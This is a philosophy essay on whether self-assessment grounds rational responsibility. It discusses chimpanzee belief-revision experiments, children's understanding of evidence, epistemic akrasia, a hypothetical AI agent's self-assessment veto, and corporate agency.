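Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, used clues that an experimenter could quickly discredit. They ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025). In the basic procedure, the researchers hid food, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose a container, then gave it a second clue and let it choose again.

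In the first two experiments, a strong clue pointed to one container and a weak clue to another, and the researchers varied which came first. In the first experiment, the strong clue was seeing the food and the weak clue was hearing it rattle. A rattle could also be the strong clue if the weak one was only crumbs.

The researchers compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that seeing the food makes the left box nine times as likely as the right to contain it, and that hearing a rattle makes the right box three times as likely as the left. If the boxes started out equally likely, the left one is three times as likely after both clues, whichever came first. So a chimpanzee that saw the food first should stay with the left box, and one that heard the rattle first should switch to it. According to *Rational Belief Revision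 in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference talk, the 15 chimpanzees tested followed this pattern and were significantly more likely to switch in both experiments if the first clue was the weak one.

An animal could make the same choices without assessing any evidence if it were drawn more strongly to the sight of food than to a rattle, and more strongly to a rattle than to crumbs. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, says in *The evolution of rationality* that he thinks many other animals would pass.

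The third experiment added a box with no clue, and the researchers then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none. They evidently hadn't forgotten the weak clue when they got a stronger one, though simple attraction could also explain this choice.

The fourth experiment compared a repeated clue with a new one. The researchers either rattled the same piece of food twice or let the chimpanzee hear a second piece drop into the box. ScienceAlert reports that the new clue had more influence. A rational model would predict this, because hearing the same rattle again adds little information. But a chimpanzee might have preferred the box with the second piece simply because it seemed to hold more food.

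The fifth experiment tested how chimpanzees respond to evidence about their evidence. A chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, which could have been all the chimpanzee had seen, or a transparent screen. In another version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. According to the talk, 22 chimpanzees took part. They were significantly more likely to switch boxes after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf. The leaf control shows that they didn't simply switch whenever the experimenter revealed something.

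Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence reflectively. The experiment avoids the simplest form of the Acquisition Problem, since a chimpanzee saw the stone before it had lost anything by trusting the rattle. But Niederl and Virányi think a similar problem arguably remains. In their view, the new evidence makes the earlier evidence irrelevant rather than merely casting doubt on it. A chimpanzee that sees the stone might simply replace its belief that the box holds food with the belief that it holds a stone. It could then choose the other box without considering how good the rattle was as evidence.

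Strictly speaking, the stone is an undermining defeater, because a box can hold both a stone and a piece of apple, but the chimpanzees may not have treated it as one. Researchers could test this by letting a chimpanzee choose between the box that held the stone and a box it has no clue about. The chimpanzee should have no preference if it takes the stone only to discredit the rattle as evidence of food, but it should choose the other box if it takes the stone to mean that there is no food in the first.

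Even a clear result might not show what the chimpanzee was thinking. Peacocke's husband also went from one belief about the world to another, and we say he assessed a reason because he could tell us what changed his mind. Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, accepts that the chimpanzees reflect but is agnostic about the content of their thoughts. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, he considers it possible that they think mainly in pictures.

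The 2026 talk adds an experiment on disagreement. A chimpanzee chose a location, with or without evidence, and then a competitor made the opposite choice. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even if it couldn't see what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with O'Madagain's finding that apes largely ignored a partner's choice, because the comparison changes both the chimpanzee's evidence and the competitor's. A chimpanzee with no evidence of its own has little reason to stay with its first choice, so it might switch more often whatever the competitor knows. To show that the competitor's evidence matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the chimpanzee's own evidence the same.

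### Tests without a history of failure

Niederl and Virányi suggest two ways around the Acquisition Problem. The first is to let an animal learn about a source from another's experience. If I see you ignore Amy's weather forecasts, I can become wary of them without getting caught in the rain myself. They think an animal could do something similar by watching how others respond to an informant.

A study of children shows why this may not be enough. In the marshmallow task, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, describe a version by Celeste Kidd and colleagues in which an adult first promised three- to five-year-olds something special, such as new crayons. Children waited about twelve minutes if the adult had kept the promise, but only about three if she had broken it. Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata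 found a similar difference when children had only watched the adult treat someone else well or badly. This is close to what Niederl and Virányi propose for animals. But Melis and Blakey point out that the children might just have formed a bad impression of the adult, and an animal could do that too.

The second proposal uses two tunnels, one transparent and one opaque. The animal first learns, in separate phases, that there is food at the end of the tunnels, that one of them hides whatever is inside, and that a person competes with it for food. It then chooses a tunnel while the competitor watches. The opaque tunnel is better only when the competitor is watching, so Niederl and Virányi treat the competitor's presence as a *higher-order reason*, one that changes the force of another reason. An animal that chose the opaque tunnel on its first attempt could not have learned to do so from past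 failures in that situation.

Such a result would be impressive, but it might not show that the animal had assessed its reasons. An umbrella in someone's hall gives her no reason to do anything until it rains. She can then take it because she wants to stay dry, without considering how the rain has changed the force of a reason. Likewise, the animal may simply want to eat without being seen. It would then be combining several facts to reach a goal, which is closer to what Hurley calls holism than to self-assessment.

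Other experiments test whether an animal can tell how good its own guess is, which is closer to judging one's own belief. Rats will opt out of a test that is too difficult, and rhesus macaques will decline a memory test if they can't remember the answer. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees were more likely to accept it if they hadn't seen where the food went.

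People use the same strategy when they settle out of court because they aren't sure they will win. But Blakey and colleagues point out that being uncertain is different from being aware of one's uncertainty. A chimpanzee might accept the smaller reward because it feels less drawn to its cup, without judging that it has no good grounds for its choice.

### How children learn to judge evidence

We can watch a child become able to assess reasons, which we cannot do with a chimpanzee. Melis and Blakey think a child gets there by repeating something she can already do. If a new colleague, Sam, says he will be at lunch and isn't, then promises a document and doesn't send it, you first revise each belief separately. Later you notice that your mistaken beliefs all came from Sam, and conclude that he is unreliable. This conclusion is about the quality of evidence, but you reached it by responding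 to evidence and generalising, which young children can do.

A child can reach such a conclusion without fully understanding what evidence is. Melis and Blakey compare this to learning what a glass is. A child may recognise glasses and say that one is taller than another before she can explain that people drink from them. Similarly, she might see that some clues are bad before she understands that clues support *beliefs*. Melis and Blakey suggest that she may learn this later from disagreements, when she notices that other people see things differently and that their views can also be evidence.

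Experiments offer some support for this order of development. In a study by Melissa Koenig and colleagues (2004), one adult named familiar objects correctly and another misnamed them, for example by calling a shoe a ball. Three- and four-year-olds could usually say who had been wrong. When the adults then gave different names to an unfamiliar object, the children who had correctly identified both adults accepted the reliable adult's name 67 per cent of the time. Blakey and colleagues describe another study in which four- and five-year-olds were more likely to revise a belief when they learned that their reason for it was bad.

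Children find it harder to give their reasons. Rohwer and colleagues (2012) asked children aged three to seven to justify correct claims to know or not to know something in a hiding task. Children under five gave a good justification for about 23 per cent of their claims to know, compared with 85 per cent for those aged five to seven. Claims not to know were even harder to justify. Children under six justified 21 per cent of them, and six- and seven-year-olds justified 81 per cent.

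So a four-year-old may be able to use a criticism of her evidence before she can defend a belief. This is some evidence against the necessity claim, if using a criticism is enough for responsibility. But a defender of the claim could say that the child already has a weak capacity to assess her beliefs and just lacks the words.

Melis and Blakey also use this account against philosophers such as Boyle, who think that reflection turns the mind into a different kind of mind. They argue that no such transformation is needed if reflection comes from reapplying abilities a child already has. But a gradual process can lead to an abrupt change in what someone can do. A child who grows steadily will one day be able to see over the garden wall for the first time. So even if Melis and Blakey are right about how reflection develops, there may be a point at which it first becomes fair to ask a child for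 her reasons.

### In praise of a cat

Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, think that most people's hesitation to call an animal responsible for anything has misled philosophers about moral praise. They compare two true stories. Angel, a human mother, ran back into her burning house to rescue her third child and suffered third-degree burns. Scarlett, a cat, saved all five of her kittens from a fire, and her burns left her unable to open her eyes.

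Borchert and Dewey favour an account on which someone deserves praise for an action if it is right and she does it for the reasons that make it right. The usual support for this comes from *Huckleberry Finn*. Huck believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he doesn't, because he responds to Jim's humanity and their friendship. He seems to deserve praise even though he thinks he has done wrong, so deserving praise doesn't depend on judging one's own action to be right. Scarlett saved her kittens because the fire would have hurt them, which is also why it was right to save them. Borchert and Dewey argue that if Huck deserves praise, so does she.

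Nomy Arpaly defends this kind of account for people but denies that it extends to dogs, which she thinks can't grasp or keep track of things like friendship and respect for persons. Borchert and Dewey reply that an animal can at least keep track of another's pain, which is enough for some moral reasons. Requiring more sophisticated concepts would risk excluding people like Huck too.

A sceptic could say that Scarlett acted on instinct. Borchert and Dewey answer that if several explanations fit an animal's behaviour, we should prefer the one that makes it most reasonable, given the animal's limits. Niederl and Virányi would accept neither explanation until the evidence favoured one of them. Their caution is better for deciding whether animals assess reasons. If we decide in advance to prefer explanations that make animals look reasonable, we can't use those explanations as evidence that animals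 reason well.

Borchert and Dewey also distinguish being praiseworthy from being a suitable target of praise. We can admire someone who died a thousand years ago, though we can't congratulate her. Rowlands worries that if animals were responsible for what they do, we might have to hold them to account, as medieval courts did when they put animals on trial. Borchert and Dewey reply that this doesn't follow, because they claim only that some actions are attributable to animals, and whether we should hold anyone to account depends on many other things.

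This makes their claim easier to accept but less relevant to whether animals are answerable. Huck can assess his reasons, though he does it badly. If we asked him why he didn't turn Jim in, he would have plenty to say. His case shows that people can deserve praise without judging their reasons correctly, but it leaves open whether responsibility requires the capacity to judge them at all.

### Could a chimpanzee be responsible for a belief?

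If later experiments convince us that chimpanzees judge how good their evidence is, anyone who thinks self-assessment is sufficient for responsibility must either hold chimpanzees responsible to some degree or explain why this isn't the right kind of self-assessment. One possible explanation is that a chimpanzee assesses only the rattle, not its own belief. But the same may be true of a young child who understands that the informant's pointing is uninformative. If so, this explanation implies that the child isn't responsible for her belief either, even though she can see what is wrong with her evidence and change her mind.

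Holding chimpanzees responsible to some degree is less strange than it sounds. Borchert and Dewey suggest that an animal's more limited concepts restrict what it can be responsible for, and to what degree, but don't rule out responsibility altogether. They also suggest not holding an animal's limits against it. For example, Scarlett wouldn't be at fault for failing to take a sick kitten to a vet, because she has no concept of medical help. The same reasoning would excuse dogs that can't learn to distrust the informant, but not a chimpanzee that usually changes its mind when it sees a stone and one day ignores it.

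We can fault the chimpanzee even though it doesn't owe us an answer. When the experimenter shows it the stone, it learns something about the box, but as far as we know it doesn't realise that anyone is questioning its choice. The man with aphasia might also have said nothing if we showed him the informant's record, but he could have understood that we were disagreeing with him. Even a chimpanzee that took account of a competitor's evidence might treat the competitor as just another clue. Schleihauf told Scientific American that humans are special because we "give and ask for reasons".

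If so, self-assessment isn't enough for rational responsibility, because a chimpanzee might be good at weighing evidence and still be unable to recognise a demand for its reasons. The four-year-old may be worse than a chimpanzee at checking conflicting clues. But when we ask "How can you tell it's in there?", she knows that we want something from her, and she tries to provide it by saying "because he pointed".

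## Should an agent always follow its own verdict on its reasoning?

An adult who can judge how good her reasons are will sometimes condemn a belief or plan that she still has. Burge thinks that a reasonable verdict of this kind immediately gives her some reason to change the attitude. A defender of the reflective view may naturally think that, if self-assessment puts agents in charge of their beliefs and intentions, the verdict should override the attitude whenever the two conflict. But the verdict comes from the same fallible mind as the attitude, and it may be the worse of the two.

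### Acting better than one judges

In "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000), Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who is working towards a doctorate in chemistry and has always thought she should finish it. Emily grows restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. But she has good reasons to leave. Her talents lie elsewhere, and the students who are thriving are nothing like her. These facts are making her unhappy, though she doesn't realise it. One day she quits on impulse, still thinking she is making a mistake.

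Arpaly thinks Emily is more rational to quit than she would have been to stay, though not perfectly rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Arpaly regards a person's best judgement as "just another belief", and quitting fits far more of Emily's beliefs and desires than staying does. *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a blog post, quotes Arpaly's view that following a bad judgement can make someone significantly irrational when defying it would make them only trivially so.

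Emily could not have said, on the day she quit, what was good about quitting, so it may seem that she was just lucky. *acting rationally* (2019), a summary of the article, gives Arpaly's reply, which uses two examples suggesting that people can respond to good reasons without deliberating. A tennis player has no time to deliberate about a shot, but we still call it brilliant. In another version of Emily's story, she spends three years taking in the evidence against staying without ever weighing it, until she realizes that she should leave. But neither the tennis player nor this second Emily defies her own verdict, so the examples don't show that there is nothing wrong with doing so.

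Defenders of the traditional view think that someone who disregards her own conclusion about the balance of reasons is reasoning badly, even if she ends up doing the right thing. This is compatible with much of what Arpaly says. In Fogal and Worsnip's terms, Emily's decision is a failure of structural rationality, because it doesn't fit her verdict, but it is substantively better than staying would have been. The two sides disagree about whether structural or substantive rationality matters more.

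Borchert and Dewey used Huckleberry Finn to argue that praise doesn't require a correct moral judgement. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, points out that this depends on why Huck fails to turn Jim in. If he is just squeamish about seeing a man in chains, he has done the right thing by accident. But on another reading, he comes to see Jim as a person like himself by spending time with him, although he never draws that conclusion. He even apologises to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he really saw Jim as his society does. On this reading, Huck acts for a good reason without recognising it as one.

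Following one's own moral judgement isn't enough to earn praise either. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who thinks killing people is not generally wrong but killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing because he judges it right, but he deserves no credit, since his reason has nothing to do with what makes sparing her right.

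None of this is advice to ignore one's own verdicts. If Emily had concluded that she ought to defy her judgement and quit, her judgement would then have been that she should quit. Arpaly distinguishes an account of what it is rational to do from an instruction manual that people could follow. Her cases show that an agent's verdict against an attitude can be worse than the attitude itself, but they offer no guidance to an agent who can't tell which is worse.

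### Believing what one judges unjustified

The same conflict can arise over a belief. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen adapts an example from the philosopher Sophie Horowitz. Sam, a detective, works late into the night and becomes confident that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner Alex, whom he has good reason to trust, tells him that he nearly always misreads forensic evidence when he works late. Sam accepts this and concludes that his evidence probably doesn't support his belief about Lucy, but he remains just as confident that she is the thief.

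Sam's condition is *epistemic akrasia*, which is believing something while judging that one is not justified in believing it. Some philosophers doubt that this is possible, but *Epistemic akrasia and the fallibility of critical reasoning* (2017) argues that it is, because our capacity for critical reasoning is fallible.

Sam has two kinds of evidence. The forensic evidence bears directly on who stole the jewels. Alex's warning is *higher-order evidence*, which means that it concerns how good Sam's evidence or reasoning is. Suppose that the warning is misleading this time, because Sam has in fact analysed the forensic evidence perfectly. Something still seems wrong with his combination of attitudes. But as Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, points out, a rule against having both attitudes doesn't settle which one to give up. Philosophers have defended three answers:

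- *The belief should yield.* On this view, Alex's warning takes away Sam's justification for thinking that Lucy did it. If Sam could keep both attitudes, he could reason that Lucy is guilty, that his evidence fails to show it, and that his evidence must therefore be misleading. He could dismiss any warning about his reasoning in this way, by relying on the very conclusion that the warning calls into question.
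- *The judgement should yield.* Michael Titelbaum holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Sam's evidence does support his belief, so he should reject the judgement that it doesn't.
- *Both may stand.* The forensic evidence can justify Sam's belief about Lucy while Alex's testimony justifies his mistaken judgement about that belief. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, defend the possibility of rational akrasia.

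### Taking self-doubt seriously

Christensen's main example is Amelia, who is flying an unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She reads her instruments, does a calculation and becomes confident that she has. Then she notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where she knows there is a high risk of hypoxia. Hypoxia is a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling fine. Her calculation is in fact perfect.

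Amelia might tell herself that the formula shows she has enough fuel, that this is what she calculated, and that the altitude has therefore not affected her calculation. Christensen thinks this argument would be blatantly irrational, because it relies on the same reasoning that the altitude gives her grounds to doubt. He thinks she must judge her reliability independently of that reasoning. Since she can't rule out hypoxia in this way, she should become less confident that she has enough fuel.

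So Amelia can't make full use of evidence that someone else could use. A person with no reason to doubt their own thinking could look at her instrument readings and formula, learn about the altitude, and still be confident that she has enough fuel.

The example also supports a reply to Titelbaum, who thinks that we can discover what rationality requires by reflection alone, and that no empirical evidence can undermine the justification this gives us. Arithmetic doesn't depend on empirical evidence either, but Amelia should still doubt her calculation. Although the correct answer to a sum is a necessary truth, it is a contingent matter whether her brain is working well enough to find it.

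Christensen admits that taking self-doubt seriously can make an agent's beliefs incoherent. Suppose Amelia correctly deduces a conclusion from two facts that a reliable friend gave her. When she notices the altitude, she should doubt her conclusion, but she has no new reason to doubt the two facts. She would then be less confident of the conclusion than of the facts that entail it, which is incoherent. Christensen thinks this is still her best option, though not a perfect one. He adds that calling someone's beliefs irrational need not mean blaming her for them.

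Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, doesn't think that an agent must always give up a belief it judges to be irrational. He describes Chitra, a student whose professors teach that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They agree that beliefs based on past experience are usually true, but say that this doesn't make them rational. Christensen thinks the theory is false, but that Chitra can rationally accept it because she knows her professors are experts. She also believes that her sandwich will nourish her, as all her previous sandwiches have. That belief is irrational according to the theory, but it would be absurd for her to give it up.

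Anya is a doctor who has been awake for 30 hours and knows she tends to miscalculate doses when tired. Her doubt about her reasoning is also a reason to doubt that the dose she calculated is right. Chitra's verdict, by contrast, gives her no reason to fear that the sandwich is poisonous.

Christensen points out that serious philosophers have defended theories on which the rationality of a belief depends partly on things other than truth, such as the belief's practical advantages. This is a reply to the objection that no sensible theory separates rationality from truth as sharply as Chitra's does. If it can be rational for Chitra to accept such a theory, an agent should follow a verdict on a belief only when the verdict indicates that the belief may well be false.

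### What people can be disposed to do

In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio argues that a person can be wrong to ignore a warning even if the warning doesn't make her belief any worse. In her example, Lobelia is in a mountain hut, working through real forensic cases, and correctly concludes that Penelope committed one of the crimes. A friend who is an expert in expedition medicine then tells Lobelia that she has hypoxia and has probably reasoned badly. The friend is mistaken, and Lobelia keeps her belief. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia may still *know* that Penelope did it, but that she shows a bad disposition by holding on to her belief after the warning.

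Lobelia would do best if she ignored such warnings only when they were mistaken. But Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that humans can have this disposition. Climbers check their knots every time. It would be more efficient to check only after making a mistake, but that would require them to detect mistakes they had failed to notice. Likewise, flawed reasoning can seem good to Lobelia, so if she holds on to her belief in this case, she would presumably do the same in many cases where the warning was accurate.

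Suppose that 90 of every 100 such warnings are accurate, and that flawed reasoning rarely leads to a true belief. If Lobelia ignored all 100 warnings, she would keep her knowledge in about ten cases and a false belief in most of the others. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than knowledge is good, so Lobelia would do better to suspend judgement every time. With a much weaker warning, such as a 10 per cent chance of hypoxia, she might do better to keep her belief.

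This is a criticism of how Lobelia handles her belief, and it doesn't imply that she is to blame. If she had grown up among people who taught her that stubbornness was a virtue, she might be blameless, but her disposition would be just as bad.

Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar criticism of akratic believers in general. Christensen denies that it applies to all of them, and Chitra's case suggests why. She could be disposed to keep a belief she considers irrational only when its supposed irrationality isn't a sign of error. People seem quite capable of this, since it only requires understanding the theory they accept.

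The argument is stronger for Lobelia, who can't simply work out whether the warning is accurate. But she might not need to perfectly distinguish accurate warnings from misleading ones. A disposition that did so fairly well could be better than giving up every belief somebody questioned. Emily's feelings responded to facts her deliberation missed, and part of an agent might similarly respond to the quality of its reasoning when its considered verdict does not.

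### A thousand warnings

Agolli explores this possibility for artificial agents. In his example, an agent examines some software and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit it. A highly reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify any error. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but still believes its conclusion.

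A designer could give the self-assessment a *veto*, so that the agent drops every conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument would support this if the agent could not tell which warnings were misleading. But suppose the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion uses an internal signal that carries information about whether the reasoning was sound. Suppose also that the self-assessment cannot access this signal, or any record of how well the agent does when it keeps a conclusion after a warning.

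Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The warning is accurate for 900 of them, which are ill-founded, meaning that the reasoning behind them was unsound. The other 100 are well-founded. The agent gains one unit for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses one for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores nothing for dropping either. If it drops everything, it scores 0. If it keeps everything, it scores 100 − 900 = −800.

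The signal is present in 95 of the 100 well-founded cases and 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 minus 45, or 50. So dropping every conclusion is no longer the best policy.

The self-assessment also uses some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check. The agent approves a conclusion if this result is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

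| Signal | Check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Agent keeps it, self-assessment approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Agent keeps it, self-assessment rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Agent drops it, self-assessment approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Agent drops it, self-assessment rejects |

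The agent correctly judges 40 conclusions to be well-founded and 880 to be ill-founded, so its self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases. But a veto would make a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion it judges ill-founded, and in 57 of those its judgment is wrong. With a veto, the agent would keep only the 39 conclusions in the top row, and its score would fall from 50 to 37.

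The self-assessment does so badly in these cases because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and most conclusions with the signal are well-founded. Of the 60 well-founded conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, 57 are among the 101 where a veto would take effect. A critic can therefore be right most of the time and still be unreliable in the cases where it would overrule someone.

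Agolli states that the result depends on gains and losses being the same size, on the self-assessment approving a conclusion if it is more likely than not to be well-founded, and on the table's distribution of cases, which is made up. If the signal had been present in 15 per cent of the ill-founded cases instead of 5 per cent, following the signal would have scored 95 minus 135, or minus 40, and dropping everything would have been better.

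The size of the losses matters too. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion subtracted two units, following the signal would score only 5, and a veto would raise the score to 36. Since Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that false beliefs are worse than knowledge is good, she could accept Agolli's arithmetic and still recommend the veto for an agent with this signal. If the signal were accurate enough, the veto would be harmful again. So the example shows that giving a reliable self-assessment a veto can make an agent worse, but not that it usually does.

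Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system works like this. There is evidence that language models contain information about their own errors that doesn't appear in their output, but this evidence is about whether their answers are correct, not whether their reasoning is sound. No one has shown that such information both determines which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning and is unavailable to the model's self-assessment.

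### A second look without the final say

We can't tell from the conflict alone whether the belief or the verdict is at fault. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company has paid an invoice twice, because two entries in the ledger have the same identifier. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and the agent has no other evidence. The agent correctly rejects the conclusion when it assesses its own reasoning, but continues to believe it. This agent should give up its conclusion, whereas the agent that found the flaw in the software needs a better-informed self-assessment.

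Training an agent so that its conclusions and verdicts agree wouldn't solve the problem either. The agent might learn to drop bad conclusions, but it might instead learn to approve whatever it already believes, and then its self-assessment could no longer detect its mistakes.

Agolli instead proposes a principle he calls *Comparative Authority*. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion, but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. To justify giving self-assessment a veto, we would need evidence that the veto makes the agent better at telling sound from unsound reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information that already guides the agent's beliefs should also be able to correct its self-assessment.

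An agent can use its self-assessment to decide which conclusions to check, even when dropping every conclusion it rejects would be harmful. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions to others, with the same gains and losses as before, and can find out whether a conclusion is well-founded before reporting it. Each check deducts 0.2 units from its score. If the agent reports all 101 rejected conclusions unchecked, it scores 57 minus 44, or 13. If it checks them first, it reports only the 57 well-founded ones and loses 20.2 units for the checks, which leaves 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The agent therefore does best to keep all 140 conclusions but check only the rejected ones before reporting them.

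People often do something similar. A woman who has locked her front door may keep thinking that she forgot to. She can go back and try the handle while still believing that the door is locked. But if she can't check and being wrong would have serious consequences, she may have to act as if her belief were false. Amelia, for example, should probably land somewhere closer than Sitka. Agolli allows for this, since he thinks a verdict can have more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes.

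This leaves Burge's link between verdict and attitude intact, because a reason to change a belief need not be decisive. It is a problem only for a reflective view on which we are responsible for our beliefs because our verdicts have final authority over them.

### Can the agent answer for its belief?

An agent may be right to keep a belief despite its own verdict and still be unable to defend it. Chitra calls her confidence about her sandwich irrational, but she can defend it by saying that beliefs like this one are nearly always true. Anya could not defend her belief about her dose this way, even if she had calculated the dose correctly, because her reason for calling the belief irrational is also a reason to think it may be false.

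Lobelia is in between. If we ask why she thinks Penelope did it, she can take us through the forensic evidence, and every step will be sound. But if we ask how she knows that the altitude hasn't affected her reasoning, going through the evidence again won't help. *Dispossessing Defeat* argues that misleading self-doubt can undermine a person's access to her reasons. If so, even Lobelia's first answer might fail, because she would be reciting reasons she could no longer use. It seems more natural to say that she has answered the first question well but still has to answer the second, which she could do by asking someone at sea level to check her reasoning.

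When Emily quit, she could say little except perhaps that she couldn't bear to stay. A few years later, she can explain that her talents lay elsewhere. In Arpaly's story, this explanation is true, but in real life it would be hard to know, since people can sincerely give false explanations of their choices. Still, it was fair to ask Emily for her reasons from the start, because she understood the question and could have looked for a better answer. Her case suggests that someone can be answerable for a decision before she can say what was good about it.

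Agolli's agent can explain how an attacker could exploit the software, but not why it still trusts its reasoning after the warning, because its self-assessment has no access to the signal. If we gave it a record of how often it has been right to keep a conclusion after such a warning, it could answer that 95 of the 140 conclusions it kept were well-founded. But it could also use that record in its self-assessment, which would then no longer reject the disputed conclusions, since 57 of those 101 were well-founded. So once the agent could defend its belief against the warning, it would no longer be going against its own verdict.

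## Can organisations and artificial agents be rationally responsible?

Like Agolli's agent, a company may assess itself without information it uses elsewhere. For example, its sales staff may know things that its auditors don't. A company can deal with this by changing who reports to whom. Some philosophers think abilities like this make organisations responsible agents in their own right.

So far we have assumed that a company can believe that the food is in the left box. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, defends this assumption by describing a small robot that rolls around a table and sets fallen bottles upright. It can go wrong if the lights are off or someone shows it a photograph of a bottle. Otherwise it represents its surroundings, has a purpose and acts accordingly, which is all Pettit requires of an agent. A company does the same when it learns that a rival has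 cut its prices and cuts its own to keep its customers. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, adds that economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List thinks that if our best explanations need these beliefs and goals, we have reason to accept that they are real, at least until something counts against them.

List accepts that even a thermostat is an agent by this standard. Responsibility must require more than this kind of agency, and Pettit thinks companies have more because they can correct their own views and speak for themselves.

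### Votes that don't add up

Suppose the three directors of a food company vote on whether a new sweetener is safe (p), whether it will sell (q), and whether it is safe and will sell (p and q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but majorities accept p and q separately and reject their conjunction. Pettit calls this problem the *discursive dilemma*. If the company adopted all three results, its spokesman would have to tell a retailer that the sweetener was safe, that it would sell, and that these two claims were not both true, which would leave the retailer unable to tell what the company thought.

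Other voting rules have similar problems. In "Aggregating Sets of Judgments" (2002), List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent views on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each voter, treats all voters alike, and decides each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could follow majority votes as mechanically as subjects follow a king, and so would have no mind of its own. Pettit replies that a group can't get others to deal with it unless it can notice and address conflicts among its views. The simplest way to do this is what he calls the straw-vote procedure, in which the directors compare the result of each vote with what the company has already accepted. When the third result conflicts with the other two, they look for a compromise, such as accepting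 "p and q" after all or deciding that the sweetener isn't safe. Either way, the company ends up with a view that most of its directors voted against.

This check is a form of reflective self-assessment because it is a judgement about whether the company's own views fit together. It requires no introspection, since any director can read those views in the minutes. Pettit even holds that companies, unlike people, form attitudes only when their members put them into words. This seems too lenient on companies. If a firm has promoted only men for thirty years without anyone proposing it, we might reasonably say that it prefers men, whatever its minutes contain.

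Pettit also overstates his case in saying that no mechanical rule will do. List describes a *premise-based procedure*, in which the directors would vote only on p and on q, and the company would accept whatever followed, including "p and q" if both passed, without anyone checking for conflicts. The proof allows this because the rule doesn't decide "p and q" by a separate vote. A company can therefore be consistent without assessing itself. But suppose the company concludes that it should launch the sweetener, and the next day several tasters fall ill. A sensible company would reconsider whether the sweetener was safe, and a rule that only runs from premises to conclusions gives it no way to do this. Self-assessment is therefore more useful for correcting a company's views than for keeping them consistent.

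The straw-vote procedure tests only whether views fit together, so three directors who all trust the informant at the boxes would pass it easily. To find out whether their trust is well supported, the company needs another procedure, such as an audit that compares his record with chance. It must also require the directors to consider what the auditor finds. If they never read the audits, the company is in the same position as an adult whose judgements about her beliefs never affect those beliefs.

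### Keeping the company to its word

Pettit calls an agent *conversable* if it can form its views in response to reasons, put them into words, and let others hold it to those words. He explains the last condition by comparing two excuses. Someone who said "I'll be at the party" and didn't come can say that she changed her mind. She can't very well say that she misread her own intention, as she could if she had been guessing at someone else's. By giving up the second excuse, she gives others more reason to rely on her.

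Once a company's officers sign a loan agreement, unhappy shareholders can't get the company out of the debt by claiming that the officers were mistaken about what it intended. Under the company's rules, the officers gave it the intention to repay by signing the agreement; they weren't reporting what its members already intended.

Pettit thinks this also explains why holding someone responsible is different from training a dog. If a manager tried to train an employee with frowns and treats, she would probably have to hide it, because the employee would resent it if he found out. She can hold him responsible openly, since that means giving him reasons he can consider, and we can do the same with a company by writing it a letter.

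He sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, which he compares to the traditional catechism's conditions for guilt:

- The agent faces a choice in which something of value is at stake.
- It is able to judge the merits of its options.
- It is able to act on that judgement, and to do so because of it.

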